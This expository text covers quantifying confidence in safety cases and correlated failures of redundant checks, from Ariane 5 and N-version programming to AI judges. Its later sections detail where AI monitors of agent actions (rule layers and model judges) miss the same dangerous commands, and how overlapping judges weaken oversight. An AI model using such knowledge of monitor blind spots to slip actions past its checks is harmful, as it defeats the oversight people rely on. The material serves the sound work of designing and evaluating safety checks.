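The assessor judges the individual subclaims the same way in nearly every row, but doubt in the conclusion ranges from 0.3% to 45%, a factor of 150.

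Averaging is correct when exactly one of the parts will apply, as when an assessor wants to know how likely a plant is to cope with its next emergency, which will be either a fire, a flood or a power cut. But Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest the partition formula for arguments that divide a system into its components, or a list of hazards into its items. If the claim is that the developer has dealt with every hazard on the list, every subclaim must be true, so confidence in the claim cannot be higher than confidence in the weakest subclaim. In the example with 90%, 95% and 80%, confidence is at most 80%, so the average of 90.5% is too high.

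Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, also distinguish multiple supports for one claim from a set of different claims. They use subjective logic, which divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, with uncertainty shrinking as evidence accumulates. With their usual settings, eight favourable results and no unfavourable ones give a belief of 0.8, an uncertainty of 0.2 and an expected probability of 90%. If two independent sources each supply such evidence for the same claim, the assessor pools it, and the expected probability rises to 94%. If the sources instead support two different claims that must both be true, the expected probability that both are true falls to 81%. Herd and colleagues also require a separate opinion on each inference, so that strong evidence does not obscure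 a weak inference.

### Taking an AI system offline within a week

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* works through an example in which every step is needed. The claim is that if people start using an AI system for a new type of cyber attack, its developer will discover this and take the system offline within seven days. Three subclaims support it:

- Incident monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day.
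- The developer revises the safety case within five days of the detection.
- The developer takes the system offline within one day of finding that the main safety claim no longer holds.

The paper assigns the detection, revision and removal subclaims hypothetical confidences of 60%, 90% and 80% based on the evidence, and their side claims 80%, 90% and 70%. Multiplying each subclaim's confidence by that of its side claim gives 48% for detection, 81% for revision and 56% for removal.

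The weakest-link rule gives the response plan 48% confidence, while multiplying the three figures (48%, 81% and 56%) gives 21.8%. The corresponding doubts of 52%, 19% and 44% add up to 115%, so summing the doubts cannot guarantee any confidence. The 48% is itself the product of 60% and 80%, so it is not a pure weakest-link figure. Pollock's principle, applied from the bottom of the argument, would give 60%, nearly three times the 21.8% from multiplication.

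Bloomfield and Rushby argue that 21.8% is exact here because the argument is cumulative. The five days for revision begin only when someone has detected an attack, so the 81% already assumes that detection has succeeded. Whether they are right depends on how the assessor arrived at the numbers, because one budget and one team may serve all three steps, as the original paper points out. If 81% and 56% are the chances that the later steps succeed once the earlier ones have, the assessor has already allowed for the shared budget and team. If they are general success rates, the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 48%. The original paper also includes a side claim for the step as a whole, with 80% confidence, which lowers the product to about 17%.

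The choice of method also affects where a developer would spend money. If better evidence raised the 80% figure for taking the system offline to 90%, the product method's confidence in the whole plan would rise from 17% to 20%. The weakest-link figure would stay at 48%, because detection would still be the weakest step, so a developer using that method would see no benefit in the work. If better evidence about detection instead raised the 60% figure to 85%, the product would rise to 25%. Detection is the first priority under both methods, but only the product rises when the other steps improve.

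To reach 95% confidence in the plan, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven figures, whether it multiplied the confidences or added the doubts. A weakest-link assessor would accept 95% in each. That would leave about 70% confidence in the whole plan if the claims were independent, and possibly as little as 65% if they were not.

In these calculations, every additional claim with any doubt attached lowers the total, so a careful case with fifty claims can score worse than a careless one with five. The minimum falls only if the new claim is the weakest. Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors raise the figure by hand to reward small, well-justified steps, although *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* objects that such adjustments are subjective and hard to reproduce. But the doubts usually existed before anyone wrote them down. Omitting the claim that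 executives will switch off a profitable system does not make them more likely to do it. In the same paper, a panel of 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, estimated a 67% chance that this worry about executives' incentives was justified. That is a rough guess by a weak forecaster, but it is hard to see why a case should score higher for leaving the question out.

### Twelve methods and their counterexamples

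Assigning numbers to safety arguments can also create false confidence. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a review for NASA, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve methods for doing this. Five used Bayesian belief networks, which link uncertain claims through conditional probabilities. Six used Dempster–Shafer theory or related approaches, which separate disbelief from ignorance, and one used weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway looked for absurd results by changing a few inputs in the published examples. They found such results for nine methods, and the other three had no worked example that they could fairly adapt.

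In six methods, good evidence for some claims could hide bad evidence for others. In one example, Graydon and Holloway took a system with 21 hazards and replaced the evidence about one hazard with evidence that was 90% "insufficient". The overall "sufficiency" of the safety argument fell only from 80% to 77%, and the method still accepted the system.

Three methods were sensitive to how the analyst divided up the hazards. When Graydon and Holloway merged nineteen of the hazards in the same example into one, the sufficiency fell from 77% to 8%, even though neither the system nor what anyone knew about it had changed.

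Other counterexamples were specific to one method. In one case, confidence that a system was safe depended partly on whether the list of hazards was complete. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in the list from 99.9% to 0.1%, confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90% to 86%.

A single counterexample shows that a method can go wrong, but not how often it does in practice. Graydon and Holloway accept that a flawed method might still be useful, but they ask its supporters to show that different assessors reach similar results, or that low confidence goes with more accidents. Only two of the twelve proposals had any empirical support, one from an experiment with 31 master's students and the other from a survey of 21 safety experts.

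The minimum rule, which was not among the twelve, would do well on the first two tests. One badly supported hazard would lower the whole rating, and merging hazards with equal ratings would not change it. The minimum therefore helps detect a single weak claim, but not an argument that is weak because it depends on many fairly strong claims.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their own method escapes the counterexamples, because reviewers must judge every claim true and every step of the argument valid before any calculation. A claim about a hazard with almost no evidence behind it would stop the assessment. Their formulas also give a sensible result for the incomplete hazard list. They multiply by the confidence in the side claim that the list is complete, so 0.1% confidence in that claim would leave about 0.1% confidence in the system's safety.

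The reply works for clearly unsupported claims, but only because the logical review requires every claim to pass. The averaging formula alone would hide a weak claim. Suppose reviewers accept twenty jointly necessary claims, nineteen with 99% confidence and one with only 60%. The average is 97%, although confidence that all twenty are true cannot exceed 60%. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that the logical review cannot distinguish a barely acceptable claim from a nearly certain one. They suggest using the product and the sum of doubts as additional checks, since both are highly sensitive to a weak claim. For jointly necessary claims, these checks should take priority over the average.

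Their report supports the new method with worked examples but does not test whether assessors who use it agree with each other or predict failures, so it does not yet meet the standard that Graydon and Holloway set. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using the numbers to supplement logical review, mainly for comparing arguments and deciding where more evidence would help.

### Lowest-element rules in engineering standards

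Some engineering standards also limit a chain's rating to that of its lowest-rated member. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems such as emergency shut-down controllers, has four safety integrity levels, of which level 4 is the strictest. Part 2 of the 2010 edition gives two routes for assessing hardware architecture. Under one of them, the level claimed for a series of hardware elements that must all work cannot exceed the level of its lowest-rated element.

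The rule only sets an upper limit on the level that can be claimed. The designer must also estimate how often the complete safety function will fail, counting every element, and show that the total is low enough for that level. For a system that acts only in emergencies, level 2 requires it to fail on fewer than 1% of the occasions when it is needed. Suppose a sensor, a controller and a valve each fail on 0.4% of those occasions. Each is good enough for level 2, but the complete function could fail on up to 1.2% of occasions, which meets only level 1.

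The standard treats elements in parallel differently, since one can perform the function if another fails. In that case, the designer starts from the highest-rated element and may be able to claim a higher level for the combination than for any element alone.

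## Checks that fail on the same cases

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket flew normally for about 37 seconds, then swerved off course and broke up. It carried two identical units for measuring its orientation and movement. One supplied the flight computer, and the other ran as a back-up. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) reports that both units failed for the same reason. The software in each tried to convert a number that was too large into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767, and responded to the error by shutting its unit down. The back-up stopped one 72-millisecond cycle before the active unit. The flight computer then read the active unit's error message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

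Neither unit was broken. Engineers had carried the software over from Ariane 4, and the oversized number depended on horizontal speed, which builds up much faster on Ariane 5. The calculation served no purpose after lift-off. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board blamed a habit of planning only for random hardware faults. A spare unit works well against those, because a cracked circuit in one unit leaves the other working. But identical units share any design error, so if a flight has probability p of triggering one, both units fail together with probability p, not p².

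Safety checks can fail on the same cases even though few are exact copies of each other, because some cases are hard for everybody. Having separate teams build the checks therefore protects against design errors less than one might expect.

### Why separately built checks miss the same cases

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, gave the standard mathematical account of this problem. Their model starts with a large population of programmers, any of whom could write a program to the same specification. For each input x, θ(x) is the proportion of their programs that would fail on it, which measures how difficult the input is. Suppose a developer picks two of these programs at random. On a given input, both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs that the programs will meet gives

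P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

When two teams write programs independently, the probability that both programs fail on the same input is the square of the average failure probability plus the variance in that probability across inputs. Multiplying the two failure rates gives only the square. The variance is positive unless every input is equally difficult, so the programs can fail together more often than the product predicts, even if the teams never communicate.

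The same formula works for safety checks if θ(x) is the chance that a check of a certain kind misses the unsafe case x. Suppose such checks miss 82% of the hardest tenth of unsafe cases and 2% of the rest. Each check then misses 10% overall, since 0.1 × 0.82 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.10. Multiplying gives a joint miss rate of 1% for two checks, but the true figure is

0.1 × 0.82² + 0.9 × 0.02² = 0.0676, or about 6.8%.

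The other 5.8 percentage points are the variance. The second check adds so little because the first one changes the mix of cases. Hard cases make up a tenth of all unsafe cases but 82% of those that get past the first check. The second check therefore misses 68% of the unsafe cases that reach it, although it would miss only 10% of all unsafe cases. A third check would miss 82% of what was left. Ten such checks would let through 1.4% of unsafe cases, compared with one in ten billion for Dung and Mai's ten independent techniques.

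Failing on the same cases matters even when failures are rare. Eckhardt and Lee constructed a hypothetical population of programs that all handle the same 99% of inputs correctly, and even the hardest inputs cause only one program in ten to fail. The average program fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000, but two programs would fail together about 145 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how many programs a majority vote would need to bring the failure rate below one in a billion. If failures were independent, five would be enough, but this population requires seventeen.

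Majority voting has a further weakness that the all-must-pass rule lacks. If 60% of programs fail on some input, a vote among three is wrong on that input 65% of the time, and a vote among five 68% of the time. Adding voters makes a wrong answer more likely on any input where more than half of the programs fail. Under the all-must-pass rule, an added check can only reject, so it never raises the joint miss rate, provided that the other checks work as they did before.

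The formula describes the average pair of programs, so two particular programs may fail on entirely different inputs. A developer who has already built two checks should measure how often they fail together, and use the model mainly to decide what to expect before measuring.

### Checks that work in different ways

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both programs come from the same population. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller dropped that assumption in 1989 and let each program come from a different method of development, with its own pattern of difficulty. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives the resulting formula in a form that suits a pair of checks. If a(x) and b(x) are the chances that the two kinds of check miss case x, then

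joint miss rate = (average of a) × (average of b) + covariance of a and b.

Littlewood and Miller's main result is that two methods do better together than independent checks would if the cases that are hard for one are easy for the other. This is possible because a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative.

Suppose the first check misses 82% of one tenth of the unsafe cases and 2% of the rest, as before, while the second misses 82% of a different tenth and 2% of the rest. Each still misses 10% overall, but only 0.36% of unsafe cases get past both, because each check catches 98% of the cases that are hard for the other.

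| Two checks that each miss 10% | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|
| Identical copies | 10% |
| Separately built, same hard tenth | 6.8% |
| All cases equally hard | 1% |
| Different methods, different hard tenths | 0.36% |

All four pairs have the same individual miss rates, so an engineer cannot tell from those rates which row applies. Multiplying the rates gives the wrong joint miss rate when the checks are correlated. For the identical copies, an engineer who multiplied and reported 1% would be wrong by a factor of ten. The Fréchet bound still holds, and the joint miss rate is at most 10% in every row and exactly 10% for identical copies. The minimum rule therefore remains valid when failures are correlated, but it gives the developer no credit for a joint miss rate of 0.36% rather than 10%.

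Ghanem applies the formula to software that one AI model writes and another reviews. Even if the two models come from different companies, they may have learned from much of the same public code, so the difference in company is weak evidence that they make different errors. Ghanem proposes that an evaluator plant flaws the writing model did not produce, then compare how often the reviewer misses those with how often it misses the writing model's own. If the reviewer misses 10% of the planted flaws and 40% of the writing model's, the writing model's flaws get through four times as often as they would if the two models' errors were independent. Ghanem reports no such measurements for AI systems that write, defend and test the same software, and presents their shared failure as a hypothesis.

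### Programs written separately by people and by AI

N-version programming means running several separately written programs and taking a vote. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested its central assumption in 1986. They had 27 students at two universities each write a Pascal program from the same specification, without consulting one another. The program had to determine from a set of radar points whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 test cases before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program.

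At least two programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if the programs failed independently. The students had written their programs separately, but when Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the problem had given them the most trouble, they gave strikingly similar answers.

AI coding agents have removed the main practical obstacle to the strategy, which was the cost of hiring several teams. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with the original specification, the same 200-case entry test and a million new random inputs. They combined five agent systems with 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting 69 programs passed the entry test. Of those 48, 27 never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, when only 115 such inputs would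 be expected if the programs failed independently.

Most of these joint failures come from one mistake in geometry. Two of the conditions in the specification ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of the programs calculated the circle through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. When the points lie almost in a line, it is much larger. The mistake appeared in Python, Rust and Pascal programs and in the work of several agent systems, so changing the language or the agent did not remove it.

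The published counts are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs failing on the same 419 inputs. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and took the majority vote of each group. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed. Voting eliminated nearly all the mistakes peculiar to one program, including those of a program that failed more than 10,000 times on its own, but it could not eliminate the shared mistake. If 18 programs make the same mistake, they form a majority in 5,406 groups, almost exactly the number that failed at least once (5,452). Requiring unanimity would not expose the mistake in the 816 groups where all three programs make it.

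Ron and colleagues conclude that N-version programming with coding agents is a useful engineering strategy, and their figures support this conclusion for the average group. The figures show little protection for the worst group, since three programs with the same mistake are no better than one. The experiment also covers only one specification.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) covered a wider range of tasks in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They collected solutions to 224 programming-contest problems from twelve models, in five languages and with three styles of prompt. They discarded the solutions that failed three basic tests, then compared the failures of the rest. On ordinary test inputs, about 66% of pairs failed together significantly more often than chance would explain. On edge cases, such as the largest input a problem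 allows, the figure rose to 72%.

On average, solutions were fully correct 88% of the time. Voting raised this to 90% with three solutions and 91% with five. Nogueira and colleagues calculated the gain voting would have produced if the failures had been independent. Voting with five solutions achieved 44% of that gain, or only 24% when all five came from one model. Changing the language made little difference, and changing the prompt made almost none.

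The groups from a single model nevertheless reached 94%, compared with 91% for mixed groups. A group's reliability depends on how good its members are as well as on how differently they fail, so replacing a strong program with a weak but unusual one may make the group less reliable. Most of the models in the study were small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the percentages may not hold for current systems.

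Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for the most critical software, where failures must be extremely rare, no test of practical length can justify assuming that programs fail independently. Suppose two programs each fail on one input in 100,000. If their failures are independent, both will fail together on one input in ten billion. A test with a million inputs would probably show no joint failures, but it would probably also show none if the true rate were one in ten million, a thousand times higher than independence predicts.

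### A rule layer and four AI judges

An AI agent that can run commands can also delete a database or publish a password, so developers often check each action before the agent carries it out. Some checks are lists of forbidden patterns, and others are AI models that judge the proposed action. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often such checks miss the same dangerous actions.

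The study used 1,119 labelled actions, of which 560 were dangerous enough to block. Yang checked them with a layer of 174 pattern-matching rules and with four AI judges, one recorded as GPT-5.5 and the others from Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus lines. The judges saw each action without the written description that often revealed the danger.

The Haiku and Opus judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 dangerous actions. If their misses were independent, about 1.1% of the actions would get past both judges, but 5.2% did (29 actions). The rule layer missed 13.4% on its own, but only 1.3% (7 actions) got past both it and the Opus judge, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Although the rule layer misses more than the Haiku judge does, pairing it with Opus lets through about a quarter as many dangerous actions as pairing Haiku with Opus.

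To compare such pairs, Yang defines a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". It answers the question of how many independent checks, all equally good, would produce the joint miss rate that the real ones produced:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g),

where g is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates (for two checks, the square root of their product). For the two judges, n = ln(0.052) / ln(0.105), or about 1.3, so the second judge is worth about a third of an independent one. For the rules and Opus, n is about 2.1. The pair of checks with the same hard tenth in the earlier example has an n of 1.2.

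The measure needs some care when one check is much worse than the other. If one misses 50% of cases, the other misses 10%, and the second check's misses all fall among the first's, then the weaker check adds nothing. Yet n is 1.54, because g lies between the two miss rates. Yang therefore reports beside every result the value that complete overlap would give. (Reliability engineers more often use the beta factor, the chance that a common cause which disables one channel also disables the others.)

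When Yang counted an action as caught only if a check blocked it outright, each pair of judges was equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.4 independent layers, and the rules paired with any one judge were equivalent to between 1.9 and 2.1. All four judges together were equivalent to 1.65. Using different companies' models did not help much. When Yang later added a DeepSeek judge, its errors overlapped with those of the other companies' judges about as much as the Anthropic judges' errors overlapped with each other.

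#### Better checks that add nothing

Improving the least accurate check in a set does not always improve the set. In Yang's results, extra rules for cloud systems cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% on the strict count. These rules added nothing to any group of three judges, because at least one judge in each group already caught every action that they caught.

Adding the original rule layer to three judges helped much more than adding a fourth judge. Yang took each of the four possible groups of three judges and counted the dangerous actions that the group missed and a new check caught. Over the four groups, the rule layer caught 86 such actions and the remaining judge caught 22. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns, which missed 86% of dangerous actions when used alone, still caught nine. A check's miss rate is therefore not enough to predict how many of the other checks'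 misses it will catch.

#### When a check asks for human review

The checks could also return a verdict of "review", which passes the decision to a person. Yang's results depend heavily on whether that counts as catching a dangerous action. GPT-5.5 returned "review" for 47 of the 560 actions, far more often than the other judges. If review counts as a catch, GPT-5.5 missed 1.4% of dangerous actions and was the best judge by a wide margin. If only a block counts, it missed 9.8%.

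Counting requests for review as catches reversed five of Yang's conclusions, each time in favour of GPT-5.5. For example, adding GPT-5.5 to the other three judges seemed to catch 21 more dangerous actions, but in 8 of those cases it had only asked for review. The choice also affects the minimum rule, which uses the best judge's miss rate as the upper bound for the whole group. That bound is 1.4% if a competent person reads every request for review, and much higher if nobody does. Yang's data include no human reviewers, so we can't tell from them which figure a real system would achieve.

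#### No correlation detected, but no independence shown

The near match between 1.3% and 1.4% does not prove that rules and judges fail independently. Only seven actions got past both the rules and Opus, which is compatible with a joint miss rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 2.6%.

Yang tried to establish independence with an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any dependence large enough to matter. The main version used the odds ratio, which is the odds that one check misses an action the other missed, divided by the odds that it misses an action the other caught. Independent checks have an odds ratio of 1, and Yang decided in advance to accept anything between a half and two. None of the four pairs of rules and judge passed. A second version set a limit on the correlation between misses. All four pairs passed, but so did two judges whose errors clearly overlapped, so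 the limit was too loose for a pass to be evidence of independence. Yang concludes that the study detected no correlation between rules and judges but did not establish independence.

Why the judges miss the same cases is also unclear. Yang tried to measure how much of the overlap arises because some actions are hard to judge, which is the mechanism in Eckhardt and Lee's model. The estimate ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on which other checks Yang used to measure difficulty and on how review was counted. The rest might come from similar training or from kinds of difficulty that the measurement did not capture.

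#### Independent but weak

An independent check is of limited use if it misses many dangerous actions. The 1,119 actions came from three collections, all built within the same project as the rule layer. Developers had tuned the rules on the first collection and patched them after seeing the second. On the third, which covers cloud systems and other areas that the default rules do not target, the rule layer missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions, compared with about 6% on each of the others. A check that misses half of dangerous actions lets through about half of what the other check misses, even if the two are independent.

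Yang also tested the checks on 558 risky code snippets from another team's benchmark. The rule layer missed 77% of them, and the judges missed between 60% and 73% on the strict count. By the lower Fréchet limit, at least 37% of the snippets must therefore get past both the rules and even the best judge. The rules' misses also overlapped with the judges' more than before, about midway between independence and complete overlap.

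The judges' individual miss rates also varied. Sonnet 5 missed 17% of the dangerous actions in the main collection of verdicts. Its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, missed 3.8% in one collection and 6.8% in another with different instructions and batch sizes. The contrast between rules and judges appeared each time, so an engineer can rely on it more than on any single percentage, but the Fréchet bound depends on those percentages. Nobody designed the actions to get past these particular checks, so the results do not cover an attacker who does so.

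### Panels of AI judges

Developers also use groups of AI judges to grade answers, and these judges make many of the same mistakes. Guneet Kohli, a researcher at Apple, tested a panel of nine leading models from seven families on three sets of questions about whether one statement follows from another. According to the blogger elmerdata in *9 Judges, 2 Votes*, the panel provided about as much information as two independent judges. It was 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate than nine independent judges would have been, and the best single judge matched or beat it in every condition. Cleverer ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the shortfall.

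Kohli measured the panel with an effective sample size, a statistic from survey research. In a common version of the formula, n judges whose errors have an average correlation of r are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With nine judges, a correlation of 0.44 is enough to reduce the panel to two. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.3.

This differs from Yang's number of layers because Kohli's panel votes, while each of Yang's checks can stop an action on its own. The panel fails when most of its members are wrong together, but Yang's checks fail only when all of them miss the same case. Four judges that count as 1.65 layers could therefore count as more or fewer than 1.65 voters.

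Two other papers suggest that the overlap is general. Yang cites Kim and colleagues, who found that when models from different companies both get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer more than half the time. Goel and colleagues found that models that share more errors are worse at overseeing each other. Ghanem reports that they also found errors become more alike as models become more capable. If that trend continues, upgrading both the agent and its judge may lower both error rates but cause the judge to miss a larger share of the agent's remaining errors.

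A single figure for the whole panel can also hide the value of a different kind of evidence. elmerdata describes a later study by Yang Shu, who gave a panel the results of running a test suite. The effective number of votes barely changed, but accuracy rose by 10 to 23 percentage points where the judges were evenly split and did not change elsewhere. A developer who looked only at the effective number of votes would have discarded the tests. Shu's result fits the pattern in Yang's study, where a rule layer that works differently from the judges caught more of their misses than another judge did. These results show only that a mechanical check may fail on different cases than the judges do, not that it is good in itself.

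### When each check relies on the others

The calculations so far assume that each check works equally well with or without the others, but people often check less carefully when they know others will check the same work. A proofreader who knows that two colleagues will read the same page may skim it, and so may the colleagues. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility.

The political scientist Scott Sagan applied the idea to nuclear security in a 2004 article, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, which examines whether more guards always make a nuclear site safer. Guards may neglect a duty because they expect others to perform it. Managers who feel well protected may take risks they would otherwise avoid. Each extra guard might also help a thief, so the site's security depends on that guard's honesty too.

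Diffusion of responsibility can cancel the benefit of a second check even when the two checks fail independently. Suppose a guard working alone misses 10% of intruders, but two guards on duty together each relax and miss 35%. If their misses are independent, the pair misses 0.35 × 0.35, or 12.25%, which is more than the single guard missed. If both guards have the same miss rate, adding the second helps only when that rate is below 31.6%, the square root of 10%.

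The Fréchet bound still holds in this example if it uses the miss rates measured with both guards on duty. Each guard then misses 35% of intruders, so the pair cannot miss more than 35%. An engineer who used the 10% miss rate from a trial with one guard would report a bound lower than the pair's actual miss rate. Correlation alone cannot cause this. The minimum rule fails here because adding the second guard raised each guard's miss rate.

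Human reviewers of AI systems can also be tempted to rely on the machine. Ghanem argues that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming an opinion is no longer an independent check, and predicts that such a reviewer will miss more of the machine's errors than one who sees the verdict afterwards. Ghanem offers this as a hypothesis to test and cites only indirect evidence for it, but the suggested precautions take little effort. Reviewers can record their own judgement before they see the machine's, and the organisation can plant known faults among the real cases to measure how many the reviewers catch. A reviewer who never overrules a machine that is known to make mistakes is probably not checking it. Planting faults during normal work, with every other check running, gives the most useful figure, because the risk bound should use the miss rate under those conditions.

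## Justifications that rely on one judge, specification or instrument

A risk bound holds only if the risk estimates behind it are correct, and one error in a shared judge, specification or instrument can make all of them too low.

A shared adjudicator is a single judge, test oracle, specification, instrument or display that several justifications rely on. A test oracle is a means of deciding whether a program's output is right, such as a list of correct answers.

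### One gauge for three valves

Suppose a workshop uses one pressure gauge to set a tank's three relief valves to open at 10 bar. The tank bursts at 14 bar. If the gauge is accurate, the valves stick on 10%, 5% and 2% of the occasions when the pressure gets too high. But if the gauge reads a third too low, it shows 10 bar when the real pressure is 15, so all three valves would open only after the tank had burst.

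If there is a 15% chance that the gauge has this fault, and the valves stick independently, the risk is

0.15 × 1 + 0.85 × 0.0001 = 0.1501, or about 15%.

The least reliable valve's 10% is now too low to bound the risk. Adding more valves would not help, because the workshop would set them all with the same gauge.

In general, let u be the probability that the adjudicator is unsound, h the probability of harm if it is, and r the risk if it is sound. Then

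risk = u × h + (1 − u) × r.

Adding justifications can reduce r but not the first term. If an unsound adjudicator wrongly passes everything, and harm always follows, then h is 1 and the risk is at least u.

The Fréchet bounds still hold if the engineer uses valve failure rates that account for the gauge. Those rates are 23.5%, 19.25% and 16.7%, so the tank's risk is at most 16.7%.

An unsound adjudicator does not always lead to harm. A wrong test oracle, for example, stops tests from revealing a program's bugs but doesn't add any. Here h is the chance that the program is dangerous when its test results are uninformative. If that chance is 50%, then 15% doubt about the oracle adds 7.5 percentage points of risk, and the weakest justification's 10% could still be an upper bound on the total risk. An assessor who can't estimate h can cautiously set it to 1.

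*On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) derives the same kind of limit for safety arguments. In its example, a protection system passes 4,603 tests without a failure. If the tests are independent and represent real use, an assessor can be 99% confident that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. If the assessor is only 99% sure of that assumption, the total doubt may be as high as 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01, or about 2%. Another 4,603 clean tests would cut the statistical doubt from 1% to about 0.01%, but the total could still be just over 1% because the doubt about the assumption would remain.

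Bloomfield and Littlewood suggest that a second justification with different assumptions could overcome this limit. How much it helps depends on whether the assumptions can fail together.

### A proof and a test with related errors

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, built a model of this problem. It works as follows:

1. The claim is that a safety system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000.
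2. In the proof leg, engineers prove mathematically that the program meets its specification. If the specification is wrong, the model assumes that the proof always succeeds.
3. In the testing leg, engineers run the program on thousands of simulated demands, and a test oracle judges each response. If the oracle is wrong, the model assumes that it never reports a failure.
4. The specification and the oracle may be wrong together, as could happen if the oracle's author worked from the specification.
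5. A system built to a wrong specification is more likely to be unreliable.
6. Both legs succeed, and Bayes' theorem gives the assessor's new confidence in the claim.

In the most encouraging example, the proof and testing each leave doubt of 0.12 on their own and 0.045 together. That is a large improvement, but it is still about three times the 0.014 that an assessor would get by multiplying the two doubts.

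The improvement depends on an unusual belief. The assessor in this example thinks that the specification has a 35% chance of being wrong and the oracle a 50% chance, but that both are wrong only 10% of the time. If the two errors were independent, both would be wrong 17.5% of the time, so this assessor thinks that a wrong specification makes a wrong oracle less likely. (Littlewood and Wright describe the association as positive, but their figures imply a negative one.) Their formula gives much less encouraging results when the errors tend to occur together:

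| Chance that specification and oracle are both wrong | Doubt after proof alone | Doubt after tests alone | Doubt after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (the published example) | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.045 |
| 17.5% (independent errors) | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.069 |
| 25% (errors tend to coincide) | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.091 |

In another of their examples, errors in the specification and the oracle are positively associated. Each is 80% likely to be right, and there is a 10% chance that both are wrong, compared with 4% if they were independent. Testing alone leaves doubt of 0.074, and adding the proof reduces it only to 0.062.

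### When good news lowers confidence

So far we have treated u as fixed, but test results can change it. A long run of passes may mean that the adjudicator is unsound and passes everything, much as a thermometer that reads exactly 20.0 degrees all winter is probably stuck.

In one of Littlewood and Wright's examples, 17,921 tests without a failure lower an assessor's confidence in the claim from 0.996 to 0.668. The assessor initially expects a system built to a correct specification to fail about 4 times in 10,000 demands, well within the permitted 10. The tests should therefore produce about seven failures, and the chance of seeing none is less than 1% if the oracle works.

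The assessor also initially gave a 0.6% chance that the oracle was wrong, and a wrong oracle would certainly report no failures. The two explanations are now almost equally likely, so the probability of a wrong oracle rises to 47%. The assessor also believes that a wrong oracle usually comes with a wrong specification, and that a system built to a wrong specification fails on about a third of demands. The assessor therefore becomes less confident in the system as well.

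A second justification can also undermine the first, even when each raises confidence on its own. In another example, the assessor starts with confidence of 0.80. A successful proof alone raises it to 0.966, 10,006 clean tests alone raise it to 0.9996, and both together raise it to 0.967. If the assessor already had the test results, learning that the proof had succeeded would therefore increase doubt from 0.04% to 3.3%.

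This happens because the assessor believes that only about 1% of systems built to a correct specification are perfect, and that the proof almost never succeeds for an imperfect one. A successful proof is therefore very unlikely if the specification is right, but certain if it is wrong. Success raises the probability that the specification is wrong from 0.04% to 3.7%.

Bloomfield and Rushby's cautious fallback for diverse methods was to take the highest confidence. Here that would give 0.9996, which leaves about a ninetieth of the correct doubt. The lower confidence, 0.966, would be just low enough. Neither rule accounts for how one result can change what the other means. Evidence differs in this respect from redundant hardware such as relief valves, where adding a second leaves the first working as before.

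Littlewood and Wright do not claim that such effects occur when real experts assess real systems. They warn that some may be artefacts of the model, particularly of its assumption that a wrong specification or oracle passes everything. They concede that some of the beliefs in the second example look unrealistic, such as near certainty that the specification is correct. They looked for the reverse case, in which clean tests lower the confidence gained from a successful proof, and found none. They prove that this case is impossible when the claim is that the system never fails, because a perfect system always passes the tests.

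Engineers can check for a faulty oracle by running a program with known faults through the same tests. If the oracle reports the faults, a long run of passes is much less likely to come from an oracle that passes everything. This check takes far less work than running another 17,921 tests.

### Test equipment out of calibration

A safety case can hide its reliance on a single judge, specification or instrument because engineers usually draw the argument as a tree, with evidence at the tips of separate branches. *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument* (Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna, 2025) describes the incident that prompted its research into this problem. After a developer had issued a safety case, someone discovered that a piece of test equipment had been out of calibration. This cast doubt on every test that had used it, across many parts of the argument, but the tree did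 not link those tests.

Their remedy is to record, for each piece of evidence, who produced it, who approved it, when they did so and which equipment they used. A program can then lower the confidence in all the evidence that shares one of these factors and recalculate confidence in the main claim.

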